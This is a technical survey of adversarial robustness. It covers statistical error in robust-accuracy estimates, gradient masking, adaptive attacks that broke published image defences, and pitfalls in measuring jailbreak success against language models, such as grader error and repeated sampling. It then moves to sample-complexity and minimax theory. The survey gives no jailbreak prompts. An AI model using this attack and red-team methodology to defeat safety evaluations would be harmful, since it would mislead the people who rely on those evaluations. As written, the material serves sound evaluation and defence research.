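Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers with TRADES, and their accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.31% with β = 3 and 70.69% with β = 6. Both networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, so the standard error of the 0.62-point difference depends on how many images only one of them classified correctly. If there were 500 such images, the standard error would be 0.22 points, and the difference would be significant for a pair chosen in advance. With 1,500 it would be 0.39 points, and the difference would not be significant. Separate samples of 10,000 images would give a standard error of 0.64 points, about as large as the difference. Published tables usually give only the totals, so readers can't tell how many such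 images there were unless researchers also release the outcome for each image.

A paired test compares two fitted networks. Comparing two training methods also requires training several networks with each method, since each random start gives a different network. Pairing also does not remove search error. If the vulnerable images that an attack misses make up 3% of the test set for one network and 1% for another, the estimated robust accuracies of two equally robust networks will differ by two percentage points.

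### Reusing a public test set

For years, researchers have tested models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept whatever scored well. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 70% under a given attack. If their sampling errors were independent, the best model would score about 1.1 points too high on average. But the errors are correlated because the models are tested on the same images. If each pair of models disagrees on 500 images, the expected excess is about 0.4 points. This is much smaller than the search errors above, but it is enough to put the wrong model at the top of a close ranking. Testing on a fresh sample of images would remove the excess.

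### Taking the worst attack for each image

An analyst who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another breaks images 4 to 8. Each leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 20%. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies would overstate robust accuracy by 30 percentage points.

For a deterministic classifier, trying many attacks needs no correction for multiple testing, because extra attacks can only bring the estimate closer to A_n.

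A randomized classifier that mislabels an unaltered image on 5% of its random draws will make at least one mistake in 100 tries with probability 99.4%, even if nobody attacks it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner addressed this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by adding a stricter count, which included only images that a randomized model got wrong ten times out of ten. One defence, which resizes and pads each image at random, was reported to have 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images that the network originally classified correctly. Under the stricter count, its accuracy was still 0.0%.

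### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Most search error in published evaluations has come from gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may be random, which makes the gradient from a single draw misleading. Or it may run so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The usual remedies are, respectively, to replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, to average the gradient over draws, and to change variables so that the gradient behaves well during the search.

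Thermometer encoding, an example of the first kind, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The vulnerability remains, because a slightly larger change flips one of the digits.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five symptoms:

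- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling within the ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius does not lower accuracy.

None of these symptoms would appear if the attack worked properly. One of them appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Combining the encoding with adversarial training gave a reported accuracy of 80% under an attack with full access to the model, but adversarial examples made for another model lowered accuracy to 67%.

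A symptom proves only that the attack is failing, and the absence of symptoms doesn't rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that researchers had begun to treat the five symptoms as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise. They argue that the test can't be conclusive because the list doesn't cover every case of masking. The 2018 paper contained a similar warning.

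### What happened when others tested the defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to attackers with full access but had no proof of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation sets the defenders had chosen. The table gives some of the results.

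| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the most damaging because it shows that adding the encoding made the network less robust. Adversarial training without it gave about 47% robust accuracy at the same radius. Training with the encoding had made the network resistant to a weak attack but not to a better one. Defense-GAN was the partial failure, as the attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training.

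Adaptive attacks were almost unheard of in defence papers in 2017, but nearly every defence paper included one by 2020. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all, including the odds test. Almost all of these defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, but often the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools.

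Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, meaning that accuracy fell well below the claim, often but not always to the level of an undefended model. They report every defence they selected, but they picked papers that each illustrated a different idea, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for defences in general. Even for a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower limit for that rate would be 79%. The result is much stronger as evidence about evaluations, because the developers of all thirteen defences had tested their own work, reviewers had accepted the tests, and every test had a large search error.

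The list of defences that withstand adaptive evaluation has changed little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and random smoothing, and considers neither satisfactory. Adversarial training scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation, while smoothing usually certifies radii smaller than an imperceptible change.

### What fixed benchmarks changed

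One remedy for poor testing by defenders is to use a standard attack that they don't choose. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They found that even papers that tried to follow the evaluation guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could report badly wrong accuracies. RobustBench then used AutoAttack for a public ranking with fixed datasets, norms and radii, which made entries on the same leaderboard comparable and inflated claims much easier to spot.

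A fixed attack such as AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested. MeanSparse's gain under AutoAttack disappeared under an attack designed for MeanSparse, and DiffPure's 71% robust accuracy was also measured with AutoAttack.

A public attack becomes less reliable with repeated use, much as a public test set does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to evaluation on test data. By that analogy, developers who adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails have used AutoAttack as validation data, so its result on the finished defence is biased. This bias has no limit comparable to the 1.1 points above, because a defence can mask its gradients completely.

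Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, which seems right. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A low score under AutoAttack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but after a high score someone still has to study the defence and try to break it, preferably someone other than its inventor.

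### Why language models are harder to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluation has become harder since the field turned to large language models. For images, the perturbation set and the true label define robust accuracy exactly, even if nobody can compute it. For a language model, researchers usually allow any input and judge whether the output is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Human experts still find stronger attacks than optimisation does, so language models have no counterpart to AutoAttack. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

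Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. A falling success rate on a fixed list of prompts can't show whether the worst case has improved, because it measures the average over that list. They also consider the objection that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions.

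The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask what this rate estimates. The answer depends partly on which requests are used. They examined the ten requests on political activities in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, and found only one for which a model's compliance would clearly violate the provider's policy.

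**Grader error.** Another language model usually decides whether a response is harmful. Let α be the true success rate, t the probability that the grader flags a harmful response, and u the probability that it flags a harmless one. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha+u\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have α = 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader has t = 0.76 and u = 0.16 on the first system and t = 0.90 and u = 0.30 on the second. Equal overall grader accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

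If t and u are known, the analyst can solve for α by subtracting u from the measured rate and dividing by t − u, as epidemiologists do with an imperfect diagnostic test. This gives 50% for both systems. The division also multiplies the standard error by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. That factor doesn't include the uncertainty in t and u, which the analyst has to estimate from human-graded responses.

For image classifiers, accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, because an attack either changes the predicted label or doesn't. Grader error also removes this guarantee for language models, since the grader can count harmless responses as successful attacks. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and the grader flags 90% of harmful responses (t = 0.9) and 1% of harmless ones (u = 0.01), about 92% of the recorded successes are false.

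**Repeated attempts.** Language model output is usually sampled at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 responses per request and the second had one.

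The average success rate for one attempt does not determine the success rate over repeated attempts. For example, the average over 100 requests could be 2% because each request has a 2% chance of success. In that case, 50 independent attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 64% of them. The average could also be 2% because two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, and then the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries. An evaluation should therefore record the success rate for each request separately and compare methods at the same number of attempts.

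Repetition also increases the effect of grader error. If u = 1% and errors are independent, the grader will flag at least one of 392 harmless responses 98% of the time, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on nearly every request.

Test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, and their outcomes are correlated. If each request has m versions whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. This factor is the design effect of cluster sampling. For 50 requests with 20 versions each and ρ = 0.3, it is 6.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. At a success rate of 20%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 6.4 percentage points instead of 2.5.

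Dependence can also help, as when we compare two image classifiers on the same images. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compares attacker models on the same samples. Their success rates against one target ranged from 2.47% (Wilson interval 1.79% to 3.38%) to 10.27% (8.83% to 11.91%). The paper tests the differences with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of paired outcomes.

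Correlation matters most when a model passes every test. With no failures in n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.58% for 520 prompts. A design effect of 6.7 would raise it to nearly 4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should change a reader's beliefs. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and a reader thinks both equally likely. After 520 independent prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. Even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by at least a factor of two only if the higher rate exceeds about one in 70,000.

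Kaur also shows that a failed attack is informative only if the attack was more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If an attempt succeeds on an unsafe model with probability 90% and on a safe one with probability 10%, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the two probabilities are equal, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. The failure of an attack disabled by gradient masking also leaves them unchanged, because such an attack fails on robust and fragile networks alike.

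### A checklist for robustness claims

- Does the claim state the perturbation set, the radius with its norm and scale, and what the attacker can see?
- How many independent test inputs are behind the figure, and how wide is the interval?
- Did an image count as robust only if it survived every attack?
- Did accuracy level off with more steps and restarts, and reach zero at a very large radius?
- Did someone attack the final version of the defence knowing how it works, and are the code and model public?
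- Is there a certificate for the same model and radius?
- If the claim ranks two models, did both face the same inputs and equally strong attacks, and are the paired outcomes available?
- For a language model, how many attempts did each request get, and how often does the grader err on each system?

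## How many observations a robust classifier needs

Adversarially trained networks may overfit because robustness takes more data than accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of test images without an attack. They suspected that the dataset was large enough for an accurate classifier but too small for a robust one, and they proved that this can happen in a simple Gaussian model.

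### The gap in a Gaussian model

Two classes are equally common, and an input with label Y has the distribution N(Yμ, σ²I) in d dimensions. The mean μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). The learner doesn't know μ. The attacker can change each coordinate of an input by at most ε.

For ordinary accuracy, one observation (x, y) is enough. The learner sets w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w. This w equals μ plus noise. The noise is longer than μ, but in high dimensions it is nearly at right angles to μ and does little harm. The standard risk is about

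$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

which is 0.3% for d = 10,000 and σ = 6.

The attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise makes this norm large. Suppose every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1. The signal then contributes 1 per coordinate to the average margin. The coordinates of w average 4.85 in absolute value, so an attacker with radius 0.25 removes 1.21 per coordinate, and the adversarial risk is 72%. If the learner knew μ, the attacker could remove only 0.25 per coordinate, and the adversarial risk would be practically zero. A robust rule therefore exists, but one observation isn't enough to find it.

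Averaging y_i x_i over n observations reduces the noise. The table shows how many observations this method needs when ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.6 d^(1/4).

| Dimension d | Standard risk, one observation | Adversarial risk, one observation | Observations needed for 1% adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.3% | 72% | 5 |
| 10⁶ | 0.3% | 100% | 23 |
| 10⁸ | 0.3% | 100% | 172 |

When d is large, multiplying it by 100 multiplies the last column by about ten. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for radii ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the average has an adversarial risk of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. At smaller radii, one observation is still enough.

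They also prove that no other method can do much better. Let μ be a random draw from N(0, I) and let σ be a suitable multiple of d^(1/4). If

$$n\le C\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant C, every learning method has an expected adversarial risk of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Always answering +1 has a risk of ½, so with this few observations the data are almost worthless against the attacker.

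The proof is a Bayesian calculation. Given the n observations, μ has a normal posterior distribution with mean m. To the learner, a new positive input is therefore a draw from N(m, s²I) and a new negative input a draw from N(−m, s²I), for some s. If every coordinate of m is at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the distribution N(0, s²I), so no rule can tell them apart.

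Before the data arrive, each coordinate of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. So m is small enough for the attack to work when n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this is the bound in the theorem. For d = 10⁸ and the values in the table, the exact version of the bound gives an expected adversarial risk of at least 49.9% with five observations. The theorem doesn't show how far a better method could reduce the number of observations from 172 towards five.

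The gap also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Again, one observation gives a low standard risk, and linear rules need about √d observations to resist attacks. But a rule that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes any attack with ε < 1, so one observation is enough for robustness too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed to train a robust network, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

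### Unlabelled inputs can close the gap

In the Gaussian model, robustness requires more inputs but hardly any more labels. The rule from one labelled observation is right 99.7% of the time, so the learner can use self-training: it labels further inputs with that rule, treats those labels as correct, and averages again. For d = 10⁸, one labelled observation and about 170 unlabelled inputs do nearly as well as 172 labelled observations. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that self-training reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as high standard accuracy requires. The total number of inputs still has to grow roughly as √d, because the lower bound holds even if every input has a label.

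Two other papers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that, in a simple statistical setting, learning from unlabelled data takes the same number of observations as learning from labelled data, up to a constant factor. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) finds that unlabelled data can make robust learning of a Gaussian mixture almost as easy as ordinary learning.

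Self-training also worked on images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and beat the best robust accuracies of the time by more than five percentage points. They also tested SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that comes with an extra training set. With the labels removed from that set, the extra images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain with labels. Generated images have since replaced the unlabelled ones on CIFAR-10.

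### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

The results above concern particular families of distributions. In distribution-free theory, the analyst fixes a class H of rules in advance and asks how many observations are enough to do nearly as well as the best rule in H, whatever the distribution.

For ordinary learning, the number of observations needed depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of the class H, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in H can assign all 2^V combinations of labels. Rules on a line that answer +1 above a cutoff and −1 below it have V = 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the lower of two points +1 and the higher −1. Linear rules through the origin in d dimensions have V = d.

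If some rule in H makes no errors, any rule in H that fits the training data perfectly has an expected error of order V/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can guarantee a faster rate for all distributions. The natural counterpart under attack is to choose the rule in H with the lowest adversarial risk on the training data, as adversarial training tries to do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail even when V = 1.

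For 100 observations, the construction starts with 300 points so far apart that the balls around them don't overlap. For every choice of 100 balls, H contains one rule that outputs +1 everywhere except at a single flaw in each chosen ball, where it outputs −1. The flaws avoid the 300 points themselves, and no two rules share a flaw. This class has V = 1. If one rule outputs −1 at two inputs, all the others output +1 at both, so the rules never produce all four combinations of labels on any two inputs.

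Now let the data come from 200 of the 300 points, all equally likely and all labelled +1. The rule whose flaws lie in the 100 unused balls has an adversarial risk of zero. But the analyst sees at most 100 of the points and cannot tell which of the other balls are in use. Even if the analyst picks a rule in H with no flaws in the balls already seen, on average at least half of its 100 flaws fall in balls that are in use, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 50/200 = 25%. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for all sample sizes into one class, still with V = 1, for which no sample size is enough if the analyst must return a rule from that class.

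A majority vote solves the problem in this example. No two rules share a flaw, so at most one of any three different rules outputs −1 at a given input. Their majority rule therefore outputs +1 everywhere and has zero adversarial risk, although it is not in H.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that some method of this kind succeeds for every class with finite V and every choice of perturbation sets. Their method uses boosting to combine many fitted rules. It needs a number of observations proportional to V·V*, ignoring logarithms, where V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of rules for which suitable inputs produce every combination of answers. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10. They left open whether a number of observations proportional to V would be enough.

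### Binomial bagging

Two papers showed in 2026 that it does. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proves it when some rule in H has zero adversarial risk. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) gives an independent proof, and also a sharper result when no rule in H has zero adversarial risk.

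Both use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It fits the same method to many resamples of the data and lets the fitted rules vote. The version of Hanneke and Shaeiri, binomial bagging, has three steps:

1. For each of the 2^n subsets of the n observations, find a rule in H with the lowest adversarial risk on that subset.
2. At a new input, collect the answers of all 2^n rules.
3. Return the majority answer.

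Choosing a subset of the observations uniformly at random is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each one to decide whether to keep it, so the subset's size has a binomial distribution.

The main result is a leave-one-out bound. The procedure deletes each of the n observations in turn, bags the rest, and tests the vote on the deleted input and everything in its perturbation set. If some rule in H classifies every training input correctly throughout its perturbation set, at most 60V of the n tests fail, whatever the data and the perturbation sets are.

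The proof uses only counting. Let q be the number of failed tests. For each failed test i, let z_i be a point in the perturbation set of x_i that the vote without observation i misclassifies.

1. The vote without observation i is over the subsets that omit i, which are half of all subsets. At least half of their rules are wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all 2^n rules are wrong at z_i.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a rule is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. No rule can be wrong at more than q of them, so at least one subset in 16 must give a rule that is wrong at q/5 or more. With a smaller share, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.
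3. Record each rule's errors at the q points as a pattern. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension V produces at most (eq/V)^V patterns if q ≥ V, where e = 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/V)^V) subsets.
4. A rule fitted to a subset that contains observation i is correct on the whole perturbation set of x_i, and so at z_i. Every subset that gives this pattern must therefore omit all the observations where the pattern has an error. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets omit that many specified observations.
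5. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^V .$$

The left side grows much faster in q than the right. For V = 10 and q = 600, the left side is about 10³⁶ and the right side about 10²³, so 600 failures are impossible. The same holds for every V ≥ 1 once q reaches 60V.

The number of observations needed does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets. A rule fails on an input if it is wrong anywhere in the perturbation set, and different rules can fail at different points. To fool the majority vote, the attacker must find one point where at least half the rules are wrong. The proof can therefore fix one point per observation and use the ordinary VC dimension.

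### From the leave-one-out bound to a sample size

Imagine n + 1 observations from the same distribution, one of which is the new input. Each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected adversarial risk of the vote fitted to n observations therefore equals the expected share of failed leave-one-out tests, which is at most

$$\frac{60V}{n+1}.$$

For V = 10, the bound is 1% or less once n reaches about 60,000 observations. The constant 60 is a round number that works for every V. Solving the inequality in step 5 for V = 10 gives at most 348 failures, which lowers the requirement to about 35,000. Even 35,000 may be far more than necessary, because the theory determines the number only up to a constant factor. For a large neural network, V usually exceeds the number of training inputs, so the bound is above 100%.

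This bound holds on average over training samples. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri bag the first t observations for every t from about n/4 to n − 1 and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. The adversarial risk is then at most a constant times (V + log(1/δ))/n.

If every rule in H has some adversarial risk, a fixed majority threshold loses too much information about how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri then average the voting shares over several initial segments of the data and choose the threshold on a held-out third of the observations. Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk in the class. With probability 1 − δ, the excess risk over R* is at most a constant times

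$$\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(V+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If R* is well above zero, halving the excess risk takes about four times as many observations, compared with twice as many when R* = 0. Montasser also covers this case, but his bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

Ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change the input, and the rates match its known lower bounds. Robustness therefore increases the number of observations needed for a distribution-free guarantee by at most a constant factor. This concerns only the excess over R*, and R* can be much higher than the lowest standard risk in the class.

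### Why the two results are compatible

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for one family of distributions, robust classification takes many more observations than standard classification. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the two tasks take about the same number when each is given its own hardest distribution, so the two results are consistent.

The Gaussian model is an easy case for linear rules. For these rules V = d, so with d = 10⁸ the hardest distributions require on the order of 10⁸ observations for any fixed target risk, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian example, one observation is enough for ordinary accuracy and 172 are enough for robustness. The attacker removes much of the learner's advantage from an easy distribution, but both numbers remain far below the worst case. Minimax rates over a small family often differ from those over all distributions in the same way.

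Even if 50,000 images are enough to train an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the distribution-free theorem therefore doesn't imply that they are enough to train a robust one. Images may be much easier to classify than the worst-case distribution, but this advantage may be smaller under attack.

The number of observations needed can also be far below the order of V for a particular attacker. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which H contains every possible rule, so V is infinite, and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant rules can then be robust, and if one of them is always right, a single observation is enough to identify it.

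### The computation that bagging requires

Exact binomial bagging is infeasible on a sample of useful size, because 60,000 observations have 2^60,000 subsets. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that random subsets can be used instead. A number of order V*, plus a logarithmic term, is enough to approximate the voting shares at all inputs at once, and the risk bound then holds with a larger constant. The fits don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, unlike those in the 2019 boosting method.

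Montasser's method, which draws bootstrap samples, also needs a number of fits of order V*. He proves that fewer than V* can be too few for a learner who can access the class only by requesting rules with the lowest adversarial risk on data the learner chooses. For some classes, every such learner who makes fewer than V* requests has an adversarial risk above 20% with probability at least one third, however many observations there are. This is because new perturbation sets contain pairs of inputs with opposite correct labels, and each returned rule gives both inputs in such a pair the same answer, so no combination of those rules can tell them apart.

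When V = 10, V* can be 2,047, although for linear rules it is only of order V. In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three fitted rules achieves the best rate. So in the worst case, robustness requires more computation but not more observations.

The guarantee does not extend to a vote of adversarially trained networks. Step 4 of the proof requires every rule to be correct on the whole perturbation set of every observation in its subset, but the attack used in training can fail to find errors in that set.

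## Optimal rates when the regression function is smooth

Nonparametric statistics assumes that the function to be estimated is smooth, rather than fixing a class of rules as the VC bounds do. Under this assumption, statisticians have worked out how fast the error can fall when there is an attack, and how large the attack must be to change that rate.

### Smoothness and the minimax rate

A function f on the cube [0, 1]^d is Hölder smooth with exponent β ≤ 1 if

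$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le L\,\lVert x-z\rVert_2^{\beta}\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } z .$$

With L = 1, moving the input by 0.01 can change f by at most 0.01 if β = 1 and at most 0.1 if β = ½. For β > 1, f must have bounded partial derivatives up to order k, where k is the largest integer strictly below β, and those of order k must satisfy the inequality with exponent β − k.

Suppose Y = f(X) + noise, and the density of X lies between two positive constants on the whole cube. The minimax risk is the worst-case risk of the best possible estimator:

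$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f}\ E\big(\hat f(X)-f(X)\big)^2\asymp n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The supremum gives each estimator's error on the smooth function that is hardest for it, the infimum gives the smallest such error over all estimators, and ≍ means equal up to constant factors. For β ≤ 1, the exponent follows from averaging the responses within distance h of a point. About nh^d observations lie that close, so the average has variance of order 1/(nh^d) and bias of order h^β. The variance and squared bias are of the same order when the bandwidth h is n^(−1/(2β+d)), and both are then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), as above. With β = 1 and 10,000 observations, this rate is 0.01 for two inputs and 0.22 for ten.

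### What an attack adds in regression

In 2025 Peng and Yang found the corresponding rate when an attacker may move each new input by up to ε:

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f}\ E\max_{x'\in B(X)}\big(\hat f(x')-f(X)\big)^2\asymp \varepsilon^{2\min(\beta,1)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The second term is the ordinary rate. The first does not depend on n, so collecting more data cannot reduce it.

The attack term arises because the estimator is given only x′, which could have come from any input within ε. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) derives the prediction that minimises the largest error anywhere on the cube when f is known. At x′, it is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values of f within ε of x′. The unavoidable error is half the largest gap between those two values over all x′. If f jumps from 0 to 1, the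 best prediction near the jump is ½, with an error of ½ however small ε is. If f is smooth, the gap shrinks with ε.

For β ≤ 1, the proof that no estimator can do better uses a function that rises and falls by order ε^β over distances of order ε, across the whole cube. If an estimator follows these oscillations, an attacker can exploit them to change its prediction, but if it flattens them, its error is of order ε^β even without an attack.

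The two terms are equal at a critical radius, which is n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β ≤ 1 and n^(−β/(2β+d)) for β > 1. Attacks below this radius do not change the order of the risk. The table gives values for two inputs and 10,000 observations, with all constants set to 1.

| Smoothness β | Ordinary rate | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |

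The critical radius is largest at β = 1. For β ≤ 1, it equals the ordinary bandwidth, which grows with β. An attack does little extra harm if it moves the input no further than the distance over which the estimator already averages. Beyond β = 1, extra smoothness keeps lowering the ordinary error but no longer reduces the attack's effect, because even a straight line changes by order ε over a distance ε. The critical radius shrinks as n grows, so the error from an attack of any fixed size eventually exceeds the ordinary error.

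The shape of the perturbation set hardly matters. An attacker who can move inputs only along one fixed direction does as much harm, up to a constant factor, as one who can move them anywhere within a ball, because the definition of smoothness allows f to be equally rough in every direction.

When TRADES uses squared loss and weights its two terms equally, its population objective minus the noise variance is between half and five times this adversarial risk. An estimator that brings either quantity close to zero therefore does the same for the other.

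### A piecewise polynomial estimator

Peng and Yang showed in 2026 that an estimate that fits noisy training data exactly can have low ordinary risk but high risk under attack, because an attacker can move an input onto a narrow spike in the estimate. A robust estimator therefore has to be uniformly accurate over a small neighbourhood of each input.

Their 2025 estimator achieves this in three steps:

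1. Divide the cube into cells of width about h.
2. For each cell, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the observations within h of its centre. Its degree must be at least the largest integer strictly below β. If the observations barely determine the coefficients, add a small ridge penalty.
3. Predict at any input with the polynomial of its cell.

The bandwidth is of order

$$h\asymp\max\big(\varepsilon,\ n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}\big).$$

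If the cell width h is at least of order ε, an attacker can reach only a bounded number of cells, so the worst error within reach is of the same order as the error in a typical cell. If the cells were much narrower, the attacker could choose the worst of many noisy fits. Widening the cells to ε adds a bias of order ε^β, which is no larger than the unavoidable attack term.

This estimator requires β and ε, but the adaptive version avoids this by using Lepski's method to choose the bandwidth. At each input, the method selects the largest bandwidth whose fit agrees with the fits at all smaller bandwidths h′, up to a multiple of their noise level √(log n/(nh′^d)). A larger discrepancy suggests that the larger bandwidth has introduced bias.

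Adaptation replaces n by n/log n in the ordinary term. For β = 1, two inputs and 10,000 observations, this multiplies the term by about three. Nobody knows whether another adaptive method could avoid the logarithmic factor. The adaptive estimator doesn't use the attack radius ε, so knowing ε improves the rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Boundary susceptibility in classification

A small change in the estimate can flip a label in classification, whereas it has only a small effect in regression. Zhang, Peng and Yang therefore had to measure how much probability lies near the boundary of a fitted classifier. Let the labels be 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability of label 1 at x. Without an attack, the best rule is the Bayes classifier c*, which predicts 1 when η(x) ≥ ½.

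The boundary susceptibility of a classifier c is

$$S_\varepsilon(c)=P\big(\text{some } x'\in B(X) \text{ has } c(x')\neq c(X)\big).$$

TRADES replaces this probability with a smooth penalty. The probability includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which the boundary term excludes, so for a fixed classifier it depends only on the distribution of the inputs.

Write E_ε(c) = R_ε(c) − R(c*) for the adversarial excess risk, and E₀(c) for the standard excess risk. For every classifier and every distribution,

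$$\tfrac12\big(E_0(c)+S_\varepsilon(c)\big)\ \le\ E_\varepsilon(c)\ \le\ E_0(c)+S_\varepsilon(c).$$

The proof treats each input x separately. If c gives the same label throughout the ball around x, the attack changes nothing, and x contributes equally to both excess risks. If c gives both labels within the ball, the attacker can always cause an error, so the error probability at x is 1, compared with ½ − |η(x) − ½| for the Bayes classifier. The difference lies between ½ and 1, which gives the factor of two.

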